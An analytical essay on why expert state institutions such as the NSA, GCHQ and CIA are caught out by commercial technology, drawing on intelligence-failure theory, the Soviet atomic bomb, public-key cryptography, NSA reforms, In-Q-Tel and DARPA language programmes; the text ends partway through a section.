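# Why expert state institutions are surprised by commercial AI progress

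## What it means for an expert institution to be surprised

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own. Making and breaking codes takes mathematics, so the agency has always hired many mathematicians. Most of what it intercepts is speech and writing, so it has also worked for decades on machines that transcribe, translate and sort language. It has the largest in-house research group in the US intelligence community, according to *The Cutting Edge of Classified* (2024), an episode of the agency's podcast. Gilbert Herrera, as director of research, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that his directorate had two jobs, to keep the agency informed about work in universities and industry and to help prevent "technology surprise".

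In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could draft, translate and summarise text and write computer code. Herrera later described it to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, as "a fundamental change in AI". American intelligence officials have said publicly that it surprised them.

Machines that handle language are close to the centre of the NSA's work, and this one came from a company in its own country that put its product on the open web. There have been other such episodes. In the 1970s university researchers published public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, in a field the code agencies had regarded as theirs. In 2026 AI companies brought the NSA news about the security of encryption itself. People who try to explain the pattern usually point to the agencies' missions,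 the legal rules on the data they may use, their budgets or their distance from industry.

Four other agencies recur in this history. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects foreign intelligence, largely from human sources, and writes analysis for the president. The Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the NSA's British counterpart. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies to do risky research for the Pentagon, which created it in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies.

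ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, the network receives a stretch of text, such as "the capital of France is", and computes a probability for every possible continuation. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to raise the probability of the word that really comes next. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, many facts and much of what people do with language, including translation, which nobody programs it to do, because all of this helps to predict the next word. A shorter round of further training teaches it to follow instructions.

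The recipe for a language model is short and largely public. The main expenses are data and compute, the calculation needed to train or run a model. In the usual design, every parameter is used for every word, so training compute grows roughly as the size of the model times the length of the text. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text take about a hundred times the compute. Developers pay for this because of scaling laws, measured regularities that link a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. The error falls so smoothly that a company can use small experiments to estimate how well a very expensive model will predict text. The laws do not predict at what level of error a model will start to write working programs, so a person could know the curve well and still be astonished by the model.

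### What counts as a surprise

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a white paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, use "surprise" for developments in technology that unexpectedly "invalidate core planning assumptions", alter a strategic domain and so require a major response. The term refers to the surprise of the decision makers who shape policy in that domain, so an institution can be surprised even if some of its staff saw the development coming. Decision makers may be surprised even after a warning, because it came too early, looked improbable, lost out to a more immediate crisis or did not suit their agenda. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in 2025 counts as a surprise under this definition because it shocked Washington, though it shocked few AI researchers.

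Older theories of strategic surprise assumed an enemy who means to deceive. Langan Riekhof and Lin sensibly drop that assumption for technology, since OpenAI was not trying to catch the NSA off guard. They sort surprises by when they arise in a technology's life.

| Where the surprise lies | An example from Langan Riekhof and Lin |
|---|---|
| A revolutionary science or technology emerges | Penicillin, a discovery of 1928 |
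| It arrives at an unexpected time | The first Soviet atomic bomb, August 1949 |
| People find an unintended use for it | Hobby drones that drop grenades in Ukraine |
| It spreads faster or further than expected | Smartphones and large language models |
| Side effects appear much later | Asbestos, a useful building material that causes cancer |
| It combines with other technologies | The internet, once personal computers and smartphones had put it within everyone's reach |

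For a signals-intelligence agency, language models fit the row on timing at least as well as the row on diffusion, where it makes sense to place them for schools and newspapers. People who work on machine translation expect better machines some day but are surprised by when they arrive.

Under this definition, a surprise is strategic only if it warrants a major response, and Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that policymakers' reaction partly determines whether it does. An institution that ignored a surprise could then argue that nothing strategic had happened. It is safer to define a technological surprise without reference to the response, as a development in technology that catches the people responsible for a policy or mission unprepared, whether or not someone had foreseen it.

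### Why warnings fail

The theory of failed warning grew out of military attacks, above all Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables in 1941, yet the attack still came as a shock. Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, set out to explain why in a 1962 book. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes her answer as a failure to see the signals amid the noise. A signal is evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the mass of other evidence, much of it pointing elsewhere, that hides the signal. The signals become easy to pick out only after the event has shown which ones they were.

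In his foreword to Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor*, the economist Thomas Schelling includes in surprise both procrastination and the contingencies "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of". SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces that passage. Elsewhere in the foreword, Schelling locates the danger less in misreading signals than in a poverty of expectations, a routine fixation on a few familiar threats. This idea also applies well to technology. An institution that judges a new technology only by how well it does the institution's present tasks (mission framing, for short) has narrowed its expectations before any evidence arrives.

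Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation can prevent strategic intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He also argued that the standard remedies create new problems while solving old ones.

Betts gives many concrete examples in his notes. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision makers went wrong partly because they preferred the latest raw reports to finished analysis. Before the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, the opposite happened, and finished analysis that played down the risk of war overshadowed the raw indicators. A rule that prevents one of these mistakes makes the other more likely. After the 1973 war, the scholar Avi Shlaim proposed reforms for Israeli intelligence. Betts matched each proposal to something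 the United States already had, yet the United States had also failed to foresee the war.

False alarms also do damage. In May 1973 the Israeli command rated an attack more likely than it would in October, but none came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had warned of the danger, and the false alarm hurt his standing so much that he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

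Betts also repeats the story of a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, told worriers every year that there would be no war, and was "only wrong twice". He was right about 96 per cent of the time, but his forecasts were worthless as warning because they missed both world wars. Sceptics about artificial intelligence could claim a similar record for much of the twentieth century, while its promoters, like Elazar, predicted things that did not happen.

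Experts know how things normally go, which can help or hinder their predictions. *In Print* (2007), a notice of Betts's later book from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes his remark that experts "usually are better predictors than those who know less", except that unusual situations can favour the non-expert. A breakthrough is by definition unusual, so experts may lose their advantage in predicting one.

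Robert Jervis, Betts's colleague at Columbia and a consultant to the CIA, looked more closely at what the analysts believed. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) criticises the American estimate of 2002 that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein had used poison gas, had sought other such weapons and was obstructing inspectors, so it was natural to infer that he had something to hide. Apparently nobody in the agencies asked whether his policy had changed in the 1990s, and analysts did not defend their assumptions because they "seemed obviously true and were widely shared".

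The popular explanation, then and since, is that the White House pressured the analysts. Jervis thinks political pressure made the atmosphere worse but cannot explain the error. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war held the same belief about the weapons, and the American agencies resisted heavy pressure on a related question, whether Saddam had a hand in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jervis also argues that at several points the wrong conclusion made better sense of the information than the right one, and that more careful analysis would have left the analysts less certain without changing their minds. He therefore separates two meanings of failure, because an institution's estimate can fail to match what happened even when its work meets the standard one can fairly expect of good analysts.

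In *Spying Blind*, Zegart (2007) blames the attacks of September 2001 on the inability of the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to adapt to the end of the Cold War. In January 2000 the CIA knew the name and passport number of Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, and knew that he held a visa for the United States. It did not put him on the State Department's watch list until nineteen days before the attacks, because keeping terrorists out of the country had never been part of its routine. She traces such lapses to cultures that resisted new tasks and technologies, promotions that rewarded the wrong things, and a structure in which no one could move resources to match priorities.

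Zegart's main evidence is that a dozen major unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies between 1991 and 2001, of which the government fully carried out 35 and did nothing about 268. She uses these figures to answer Betts. She agrees with him that even the best systems "will have big failures", but replies that the American agencies were "nowhere close to being the best". So little reform had taken place that nobody can cite September 2001 as proof that reform is futile. But the figures cannot show that the missing reforms would have worked, and Zegart grants that no one will ever know whether better agencies could have stopped the plot.

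Betts and Zegart are partly addressing different questions. Betts describes a minimum level of failure that reform cannot eliminate, while Zegart measures how much worse than that minimum the agencies did. Betts himself favours modest, incremental change, so they mainly disagree about how much reform can achieve, and the evidence since 2001 partly supports each side. The Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, in which Zegart extends her argument to artificial intelligence and other new technologies, credits the reforms after the attacks with stunning successes against terrorists. This shows that agencies can change, but they did so after a catastrophe and in response to the threat behind it, and the next demand for adaptation came from technology.

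A study of failures alone cannot settle this. Jervis raises this objection to his own book, since showing that a factor causes failure also requires checking that it is missing where things went well. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, did that for surprise attacks in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, where American intelligence succeeded, and adds a catalogue of attacks and plots that failed. In his cases, success came from precise, tactical-level intelligence combined with receptivity, the readiness of decision makers to believe a warning and act on it. He rejects the view that warnings get lost in noise or that analysts lack imagination.

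Dahl's conclusion is the most hopeful of the group and the hardest to apply to technology. An attack has a date and a target, so a warning about it can be exact. Officials had heard for years that "AI will transform intelligence work", but that is as vague as "Japan may attack somewhere". A precise warning about a technology would have to be something like a measured result, or a working system that sceptical officials could try on their own documents.

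Secrecy makes intelligence agencies less receptive to outside information. Casimir Yost ran the Strategic Futures Group at the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US agencies. In *No End to National Security Surprises* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2024), he describes a workforce "accustomed to believing that all wisdom resides on their classified systems". He adds that fear of leaks and foreign spies has led the agencies to put up legal and budgetary barriers to talking with outsiders. When news appears in a public research paper, such habits hinder the people who most need to read it.

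### The Soviet bomb, August 1949

All these theories come from attacks and political upheavals, so they should also be tried on a technology. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that this was at least five years earlier than American estimates, citing a memorandum that the CIA's director sent to President Truman on 6 July 1948. But that memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), gives mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The bomb therefore came about ten months before the first date and a little under four years before the second.

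People disagreed at the time about which of the two counted as the prediction. A few weeks after the test, the director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, said "I don't think we were taken by surprise", reasoning that the estimate was off by a "few months". Not everyone in Congress accepted this (William Burr, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*).

In October 1946 the CIA's analysts expected a Soviet atomic bomb at some time between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that the Soviet Union could build one before 1953. They repeated their 1948 estimate in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), by a member of the CIA's history staff, observes that the projections became "more precise but less accurate" with more analysis.

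These analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers, and many had worked in the intelligence section of the American wartime bomb project. They began their reasoning with the uranium supply. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, containing 50 per cent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 per cent. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little even of this low-grade ore. The West had also bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. For a timetable, the analysts had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience, as the 1948 memorandum states explicitly.

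In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January the reported output was 30 tons a month. The entire United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium this pure is used to extract uranium metal from ore, and no other use could account for such a quantity. Wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported the engineer's numbers, and shipping papers showed rail cars bound for a uranium works outside Moscow. Judging by the amount of calcium, the Soviets might have been producing 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

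In a June 1947 report, the analysts inferred from the calcium that the Soviets were building two reactors to make plutonium. They then set the inference aside because the estimated ore reserves could not support a project of that size. The estimate was wrong. The Soviets were already mining uranium in the Urals, though Western intelligence had no direct evidence of it. A year later, the memorandum to Truman said that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. The CIA raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets would have by 1955 but did not change its forecast date for the first one.

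Jervis's account explains this far better than noise does. The analysts had a strong signal and had worked out on paper what it meant, but they let a belief that looked like hard science override the evidence against it. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist of the period, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that people from the laboratory were not used to trusting intelligence from spies. He also mentions that the office wrote about eighty estimates between 1946 and 1949 but none on the Soviet bomb, because Berlin and the Italian elections seemed more urgent. The calcium story calls for some caution because Steury draws heavily on Lowenhaupt's memoirs for it, and the documents behind those memoirs are not available.

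One part of the system worked. The Air Force unit responsible for detecting tests did not need to know when the bomb would come. On 1 September an American weather plane carried the unit's filters on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska, and Washington learned of the test from the radioactive debris they collected.

### Four questions

The theories disagree about at what stage a warning usually fails. Four questions, asked in order, help locate that stage in any particular episode, from 1970s cryptography to 2020s language models.

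1. Was the evidence available? If it was not, the institution failed only in Jervis's first sense, and better analysts would not have helped. In 1949 the calcium was visible and the mines in the Urals were not.

2. Did anyone in the institution read it correctly? Someone has to be able to. An organisation's capacity to recognise and use outside knowledge, its absorptive capacity, depends on its doing related work itself. Yet the CIA's physicists had done more than related work, and it was their own experience that misled them.

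3. Did leaders believe them? Betts expects the trouble here, and Dahl makes receptivity half of success. Truman never had the chance to disbelieve a correct date, since every estimate that reached him named a later one.

4. Could the institution act? An agency may have seen the thing coming, and its director may have agreed, and it may still lack the money, the computers, the staff or the legal right to use the data. Then what looks from outside like surprise is something else, and another warning would not have cured it.

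## 1970–2001: commercial technology overtakes the code agencies

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, the number or machine setting used to scramble and unscramble a text. Governments sent keys by courier. A network of a thousand stations needs almost half a million keys for every pair to communicate privately. James Ellis, who worked in the branch of GCHQ that makes codes for the British government, wondered whether the sender needed a secret at all.

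Ellis drew on a wartime idea from Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company (retold in Schneier 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). The person receiving a call adds noise to the line. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, but the receiver knows what he added and can subtract it, so the sender needs no secret. Ellis argued in two classified papers of 1970 that digital and analogue codes could work this way, though he lacked the mathematics to build one. GCHQ released the papers only in 2016 (The Aperiodical, *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*).

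Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist at GCHQ, supplied the mathematics in 1973. In the version now in general use, the receiver chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, keeps them private, and publishes their product N and an exponent e. Anyone can encrypt a message, written as a number smaller than N, by raising it to the power e, dividing by N and sending the remainder. The receiver decrypts it the same way with another exponent, d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). With the primes 3 and 11, N is 33, and e = 3 goes with d = 7. The message 4 is encrypted as 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33. The receiver divides 31⁷ by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper who wants d must first factor N into its primes, which is easy for 33 but was infeasible in the 1970s for a number several hundred digits long.

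In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. They publicly choose a prime p and a number g. Each picks a secret number, a or b, and sends the other the remainder of gᵃ or gᵇ after division by p. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of gᵃᵇ, which a listener cannot easily work out from the numbers they exchanged.

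Nobody outside knew any of this. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea of public-key cryptography and the key exchange that Williamson had found. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, arrived at essentially the same method as Cocks, now called RSA after their initials.

### What secrecy cost

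GCHQ made almost no use of its lead of three or four years. One reason was that the arithmetic was slow on the computers of the day. Another was that its customers were ministries and armed forces, which already had couriers and whose correspondents all knew one another, so they had little use for a method that lets strangers communicate securely. Those who needed it most, such as banks and later online shops, could not ask for it because they did not know it existed.

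Diffie and Hellman's paper introduced the digital signature, which lets anyone check who wrote a message. The NSA's biographical sketch, *Whitfield Diffie*, quotes a nomination for the agency's Hall of Honor according to which he "created an entire new field of scientific inquiry". GCHQ had some of the field's main results, but only three mathematicians and their cleared colleagues could develop them, while thousands of people could build on the published work. In *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, Singh (1999) reports that when Diffie visited Ellis in 1982, Ellis would say little except that the outsiders had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had.

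Secrecy also left GCHQ unable to judge its lead. When a university group finds something first, its rivals' papers, questions and attempts to break the result show how close they are. GCHQ could not ask the questions that would have shown how far behind Stanford was.

GCHQ made the British work public in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, by posting on the web a history he had written ten years earlier. Gutmann (1997) passed the news to a mailing list of cryptographers in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973*. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

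The NSA first tried to contain the open work. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned the main American society of electrical engineers that its meetings and journals on cryptography might break weapons export laws. He wrote as a private member, and the agency denied having prompted him. In 1978 the government placed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, then lifted them after the inventors went to the press. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, turned to persuasion, and in the early 1980s the agency settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send it their papers before publication. The scheme might have delayed a dangerous result, but it could not stop the companies that were about to start selling encryption based on the mathematics.

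This is an odd case of surprise. Under the definition used here, the code agencies were caught unprepared, yet GCHQ had the evidence, and someone there understood it correctly because he had made the invention himself. GCHQ had no idea that outsiders would want the invention and could discover it for themselves.

### The NSA in the 1990s

The NSA built its methods around signals that travel through the air, which a well-placed antenna can pick up without the sender finding out. In the 1990s telephone companies moved their long-distance traffic into optical fibre, which carries light inside glass and gives off almost nothing to intercept. Mobile telephones added a vast number of small transmitters whose signals carry only a few miles. The internet split messages into packets and mixed a target's traffic with everyone else's. Web browsers began to use RSA to protect credit-card numbers in online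 purchases, which brought strong encryption to the public.

The US government tried to slow the spread of encryption by restricting exports. In 1993 it offered manufacturers an NSA-designed encryption chip called Clipper, for which the authorities would hold a spare key, but hardly anyone bought it. Nextgov (1999) reported that the NSA had the world's largest pool of supercomputers but was still overwhelmed by encryption, fibre-optic cable and the volume of communications.

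Lieutenant General Michael Hayden, who became NSA director in 1999, blamed some of the trouble on habits from the Cold War, when funding was steady and "we knew who the enemy was". That August he commissioned two reviews and gave each team 60 days. The New Enterprise Team had 19 agency managers, and the External Team had five outside experts. The NSA released both reports in October 2000.

*New Enterprise Team (NETeam) Recommendations*, written by NSA managers in October 1999, criticized the agency more harshly than most outsiders did. It described an "insular, sometimes arrogant culture" and an industrial-age monopoly that cared more about its tradecraft than about the people who used its intelligence. It called the agency ripe for divestiture because its separate skills were worth more than the institution as a whole. One interviewee complained that the NSA wanted to control its partners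 and do everything itself. Although the agency's job was to master the world's communications, the report had to recommend giving staff access to the internet so that they could work with outsiders.

The NSA's *External Team Report* (2000), written by five outsiders who interviewed more than a hundred people, traces the agency's loss of its technical lead to its best years. In the 1970s and 1980s an elite workforce stayed ahead of private companies, and the agency got used to making everything itself. Then commercial networks grew rapidly while its budget shrank, and by 1999, the team wrote, "NSA can no longer lead the private sector". Managers kept the old habits. They counted their own staff and buildings as free, so building a system usually looked cheaper than buying one. When money ran short, they cut every programme by the same share, which protected old systems at the expense of new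 ones.

Senior employees mostly blamed the budget. The outsiders unanimously disagreed, writing that the management problems would be the same if the money were restored. They also wrote that earlier studies had made good recommendations, almost none of which the agency had carried out in any meaningful way. Zegart found much the same across the intelligence agencies.

In their report they wrote, "The staff knows NSA is falling behind", and in the same passage they described a culture that discouraged people from sending bad news up the chain of command. Wohlstetter's idea of noise obscuring the signal therefore explains very little here, because employees had recognized the signal but it stopped somewhere between them and the director's office.

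Both reports deserve some skepticism. The new director who ordered them wanted a mandate for change, the outsiders came from industry and recommended its practices, and the managers said they had deliberately left out the agency's strengths. But the two teams worked separately and agreed on nearly everything.

The managers had written that the development of computer systems was out of control, with no single office overseeing it, and events soon supported them on this point. On 24 January 2000, ten weeks into a programme that Hayden called "100 Days of Change", the network at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland failed and stayed down for about three days. The agency could still collect signals but could not process them. The network failed because it had grown beyond what the agency understood, not because of an attack.

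### How distance from industry leads to surprise

"Insularity" sounds like a character flaw. Research on companies suggests a mechanism that would operate even in an agency full of modest people.

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that firms, like individuals, learn by linking new information to what they already know. Students who have mastered algebra, for example, find calculus easier. A firm that does its own research therefore gains both the results and absorptive capacity, the ability to understand other people's research. Cohen and Levinthal also warn that a firm that fails to invest in a field early may find it hard to catch up later because it can no longer tell which news matters.

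By this reasoning the NSA should have been safe from surprise, since few employers did more related work. But another part of the argument is that people who work together develop a common language, which speeds up their own conversation and makes outsiders harder for them to understand. If this goes far enough, it produces the "not invented here" syndrome, in which a group comes to believe that nobody outside could have anything important to tell it. Expertise therefore protects an organisation against surprise only while its people keep talking to others who think differently.

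Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, had already measured something like this in 50 project teams at the isolated research laboratory of a large American corporation. On one random day a week for fifteen weeks, the laboratory's 345 professionals listed everyone they had talked to about work. Managers who knew the projects rated each project's technical performance from 1 to 7.

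| Average time members had spent on the project | Average performance rating |
|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

Katz and Allen fitted a curve to smoothed versions of these data: performance = 4.89 × T^0.27 × e^(−0.10T), where T is average tenure in years. The T^0.27 factor rises as members learn to work together. The exponential factor falls, on their reading, as the team cuts itself off. The product peaks at 0.27/0.10, or 2.7 years. Among teams past two and a half years, those with longer tenure talked significantly less to professionals outside the company. In the abstract of the published article, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), they attribute the decline mainly to reduced contact within the team and with outside sources.

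The study observed one laboratory once, and its ratings are managers' opinions. Weak projects may also drag on, which would produce long tenure without any loss of curiosity. Still, the study tested whether the decline came from older staff or from people who had been with the company too long, which matters a good deal for the NSA. After controlling for time on the project, neither age nor years with the company had a significant effect, and years with the company had a slightly positive association with performance.

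The External Team had complained that the NSA hired most people straight from college and kept them for life. Katz and Allen's evidence suggests that a career at one employer does no harm in itself, provided people keep changing teams. The External Team also observed that the agency was slow, and perhaps reluctant, to move from old targets to new ones. This is more worrying, because people who stay on an old target tend to stay with the same colleagues.

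Clearances, secrecy and pay make matters worse for a secret agency than for a corporate laboratory. A security clearance takes months and excludes most foreigners, so an expert from industry cannot join for a year to challenge how things are done. Staff cannot discuss their real problems with anyone who lacks a clearance. In 1999 private employers offered graduates in the most sought-after fields about 30 per cent more than the NSA did, and the gap was wider for managers. That year the agency replaced only about a quarter of the critically skilled people who had retired the year before.

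The barrier hardest to see from inside an agency is the ban on publishing. Researchers learn unpublished news by exchanging it, and people who may not publish have little to offer in return. They can read every journal, but journals report finished work, so they miss the talk about what is going well this month. Cocks, for example, could not have learned in 1975 that Diffie and Hellman were close to the results they later published.

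The result is an agency that depends on a few people with outside contacts, whom Cohen and Levinthal call gatekeepers. They argue that gatekeepers work badly when technology changes quickly and unpredictably, because nobody can know in advance which part of the organisation needs which piece of news. It is then better for many people to have outside contacts. Even a good gatekeeper can only pass news on to colleagues who know enough to understand it.

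All this mattered less in the early decades, because the agencies had less outside work to miss. The National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) points out that in 1945 an American agency could keep up with science fairly easily, since most of the world's research and manufacturing was in the United States. An institution could keep the same habits for fifty years and fall steadily further behind the frontier.

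The External Team's five outsiders told the NSA not to duplicate what companies were doing and to buy their products or support their research. That saves money, but Cohen and Levinthal would expect an agency that only buys to lose the ability to tell good products from bad ones. The team partly guarded against this by asking for a separately funded programme of pure research, independent of the operational offices, to anticipate where technology was going.

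### In-Q-Tel

The CIA had built the U-2 spy plane and the first reconnaissance satellites, but by 1998 its leaders could see that companies were setting the pace in information technology. In February 1999 it tried a different remedy by having a group of private citizens set up a nonprofit company, soon renamed In-Q-Tel. In-Q-Tel invests public money in young technology companies and helps them adapt their products for intelligence work. It does only unclassified work and does not have to follow the federal purchasing rules, which removes two of the obstacles that kept small firms away.

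Business Executives for National Security's *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001) was an early assessment of In-Q-Tel, ordered by Congress and written by a panel of thirty business people. The part of the scheme meant to reach outside companies worked at once. After newspapers described In-Q-Tel as the CIA's venture capitalist, more than 250 small firms sent in ideas, and within two years it had heard from over 750 companies and signed contracts with 23. One CIA user reported that a product on trial did in minutes what his technicians had said would take two or three days.

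In-Q-Tel struggled to get products into the CIA. Only three had reached a trial there, and a new one might have to pass as many as six review boards. The panel found that the thirteen-person office linking In-Q-Tel to the rest of the agency spent more effort on oversight than on introductions. Analysts learned more about In-Q-Tel from the press than from the CIA. The panel named "not invented here" as an obstacle, and its chairman located the attitude "three levels down and below", according to Route Fifty's *Give In-Q-Tel more time, review panel says* (2001). Cohen and Levinthal would have predicted most of this, because the CIA had built a very good gatekeeper but done little to prepare the people it was supposed to inform.

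*Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025) estimates that In-Q-Tel had backed more than 800 companies and spent at least $1.8 billion by 2025. Its early choices included Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. In 2003 it funded Keyhole, a mapping company that became Google Earth. In-Q-Tel's staff examine about a thousand companies a year and write up what they find, including on firms they turn down.

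That research is relevant to whether the agency is surprised. In-Q-Tel's chief executive, Steve Bowsher, recalls a CIA director of science and technology who said its value to him was "no surprises", because whenever somebody told him about a relevant technology, he had already been briefed on it six months before. Bowsher is repeating a customer's compliment, so the story proves little, but it does describe the service needed to prevent surprise. The method is also limited by the amount of money involved. The totals work out at a little over $2 million per company, which matters to a start-up looking for its first customers, but a laboratory that can raise far more elsewhere has less reason to give In-Q-Tel access.

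### Did the NSA adapt after 2001?

There is a good case that it did. In 1999 reviewers had feared for the agency's survival, but after the attacks of September 2001 its budget grew quickly, and Hayden continued his reforms. Route Fifty's *NSA has three-pronged systems plan* (2003) reports that he was bringing in managers from outside and buying new technology for analysis. Documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, gave to journalists in 2013 describe an agency that collected from fibre-optic cables on an enormous scale, drew on the data of the largest American internet companies and had found ways around much commercial encryption.

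Some of the money went to Trailblazer, the main modernisation programme of those years, which cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars and ended in 2006 with little to show for it. Most of the agency's success came from learning to exploit technologies that companies had already deployed, such as mobile phones and fibre-optic cable, which was well established by 2001. Catching up was a real achievement, but it is different from anticipating the next technology.

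The best evidence that the code agencies could adapt to commercial technology is a smaller episode. In 2006 engineers at Google published a paper on Bigtable, a database that spreads enormous tables over thousands of cheap computers. NSA engineers built their own version, Accumulo, adding a label to every cell to control who could see it, and the agency released the program to the public in 2011. It helped that the NSA already had more data than it could store, and that its engineers could see on first reading how the paper would be useful.

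## 1987–2020: how state programmes defined progress in language technology

The agencies should have noticed progress in language technology even more easily than Bigtable. The US government had paid for research on language technology since the 1950s. Government offices also chose many of the field's problems and ran the contests that measured progress, so one would expect them to notice a change first.

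DARPA's involvement began in 1971 with a five-year speech programme. The goal was a system that could follow connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and errors of meaning below 10 per cent. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) describes two rival designs from Carnegie Mellon University, Hearsay and Dragon. Hearsay grew into a general platform for complex problem-solving programs. Dragon used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as sounds produced by a hidden sequence of words and learns from recordings how the sounds and words are related. Researchers were still using hidden Markov models in 2020. But the programme's immediate results were modest, and DARPA did not resume serious work on speech until 1984.

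### The shared task

Speech recognition had a poor reputation by then. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had suggested that people in the field ask themselves why they were working in it. Olive, the manager of DARPA's main translation programme, was still quoting the remark to colleagues in *Language Research at DARPA* (2006).

From 1987 DARPA organised most of its speech and language research as shared tasks, which it called "common tasks". According to a summary of a talk on the method by AAAS (2011), the American science association, DARPA's original motive was to protect itself against fraud. The sponsor picks a problem and a scoring formula. Every team gets the same training data and later runs its system on test material it has not seen. A neutral body, usually the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), computes the scores. The teams then meet to explain what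 they did, and before the next round anyone can copy the methods that worked. In a 2002 talk, *Human Language Technology*, Wayne invited groups without DARPA contracts to take part too. DARPA could not pay them, but it covered the cost of running the tests.

The Message Understanding Conferences, which began in 1987 with naval messages, are a good example of how state programmes defined progress. In the 1991 round, each system read news stories about terrorism in Latin America and filled in a form with the type of attack, the date, the place, the perpetrators and the victims. The scorers computed recall, the share of the correct entries that the system found, and precision, the share of its entries that were correct. If a story called for ten entries and a system made eight, six of them right, its recall was 60 per cent and its precision 75 per cent. Neither number measured anything else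 the system could do with the story. By 1993 DARPA's annual workshop also covered speech recognition, document retrieval and machine translation (Bates 1993).

Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, considers shared tasks a critical part of AI's shift from hand-written rules to learning from large datasets. Under shared tasks, a team with hand-written rules could no longer impress a sponsor with its best example, and programs that learned from data kept winning.

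DARPA also funded neural networks when they were out of fashion. It started a Deep Learning programme in 2009, according to AI Magazine (2020), three years before a deep network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In *Powerful But Limited*, a slide deck from her time as DARPA's director, Prabhakar lists the AI laboratories of Facebook and Baidu among the commercial results of the agency's language research.

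### What the programmes measured

In 2002 Wayne managed two programmes that split the work of reading foreign material into steps. EARS turned speech into text. TIDES found the relevant documents, extracted facts from them, summarised them and translated them, with separate research and tests for each step. EARS systems got 15 to 30 per cent of the words wrong in broadcasts and 25 to 50 per cent in conversations. Wayne wanted error rates of 5 to 10 per cent within five years.

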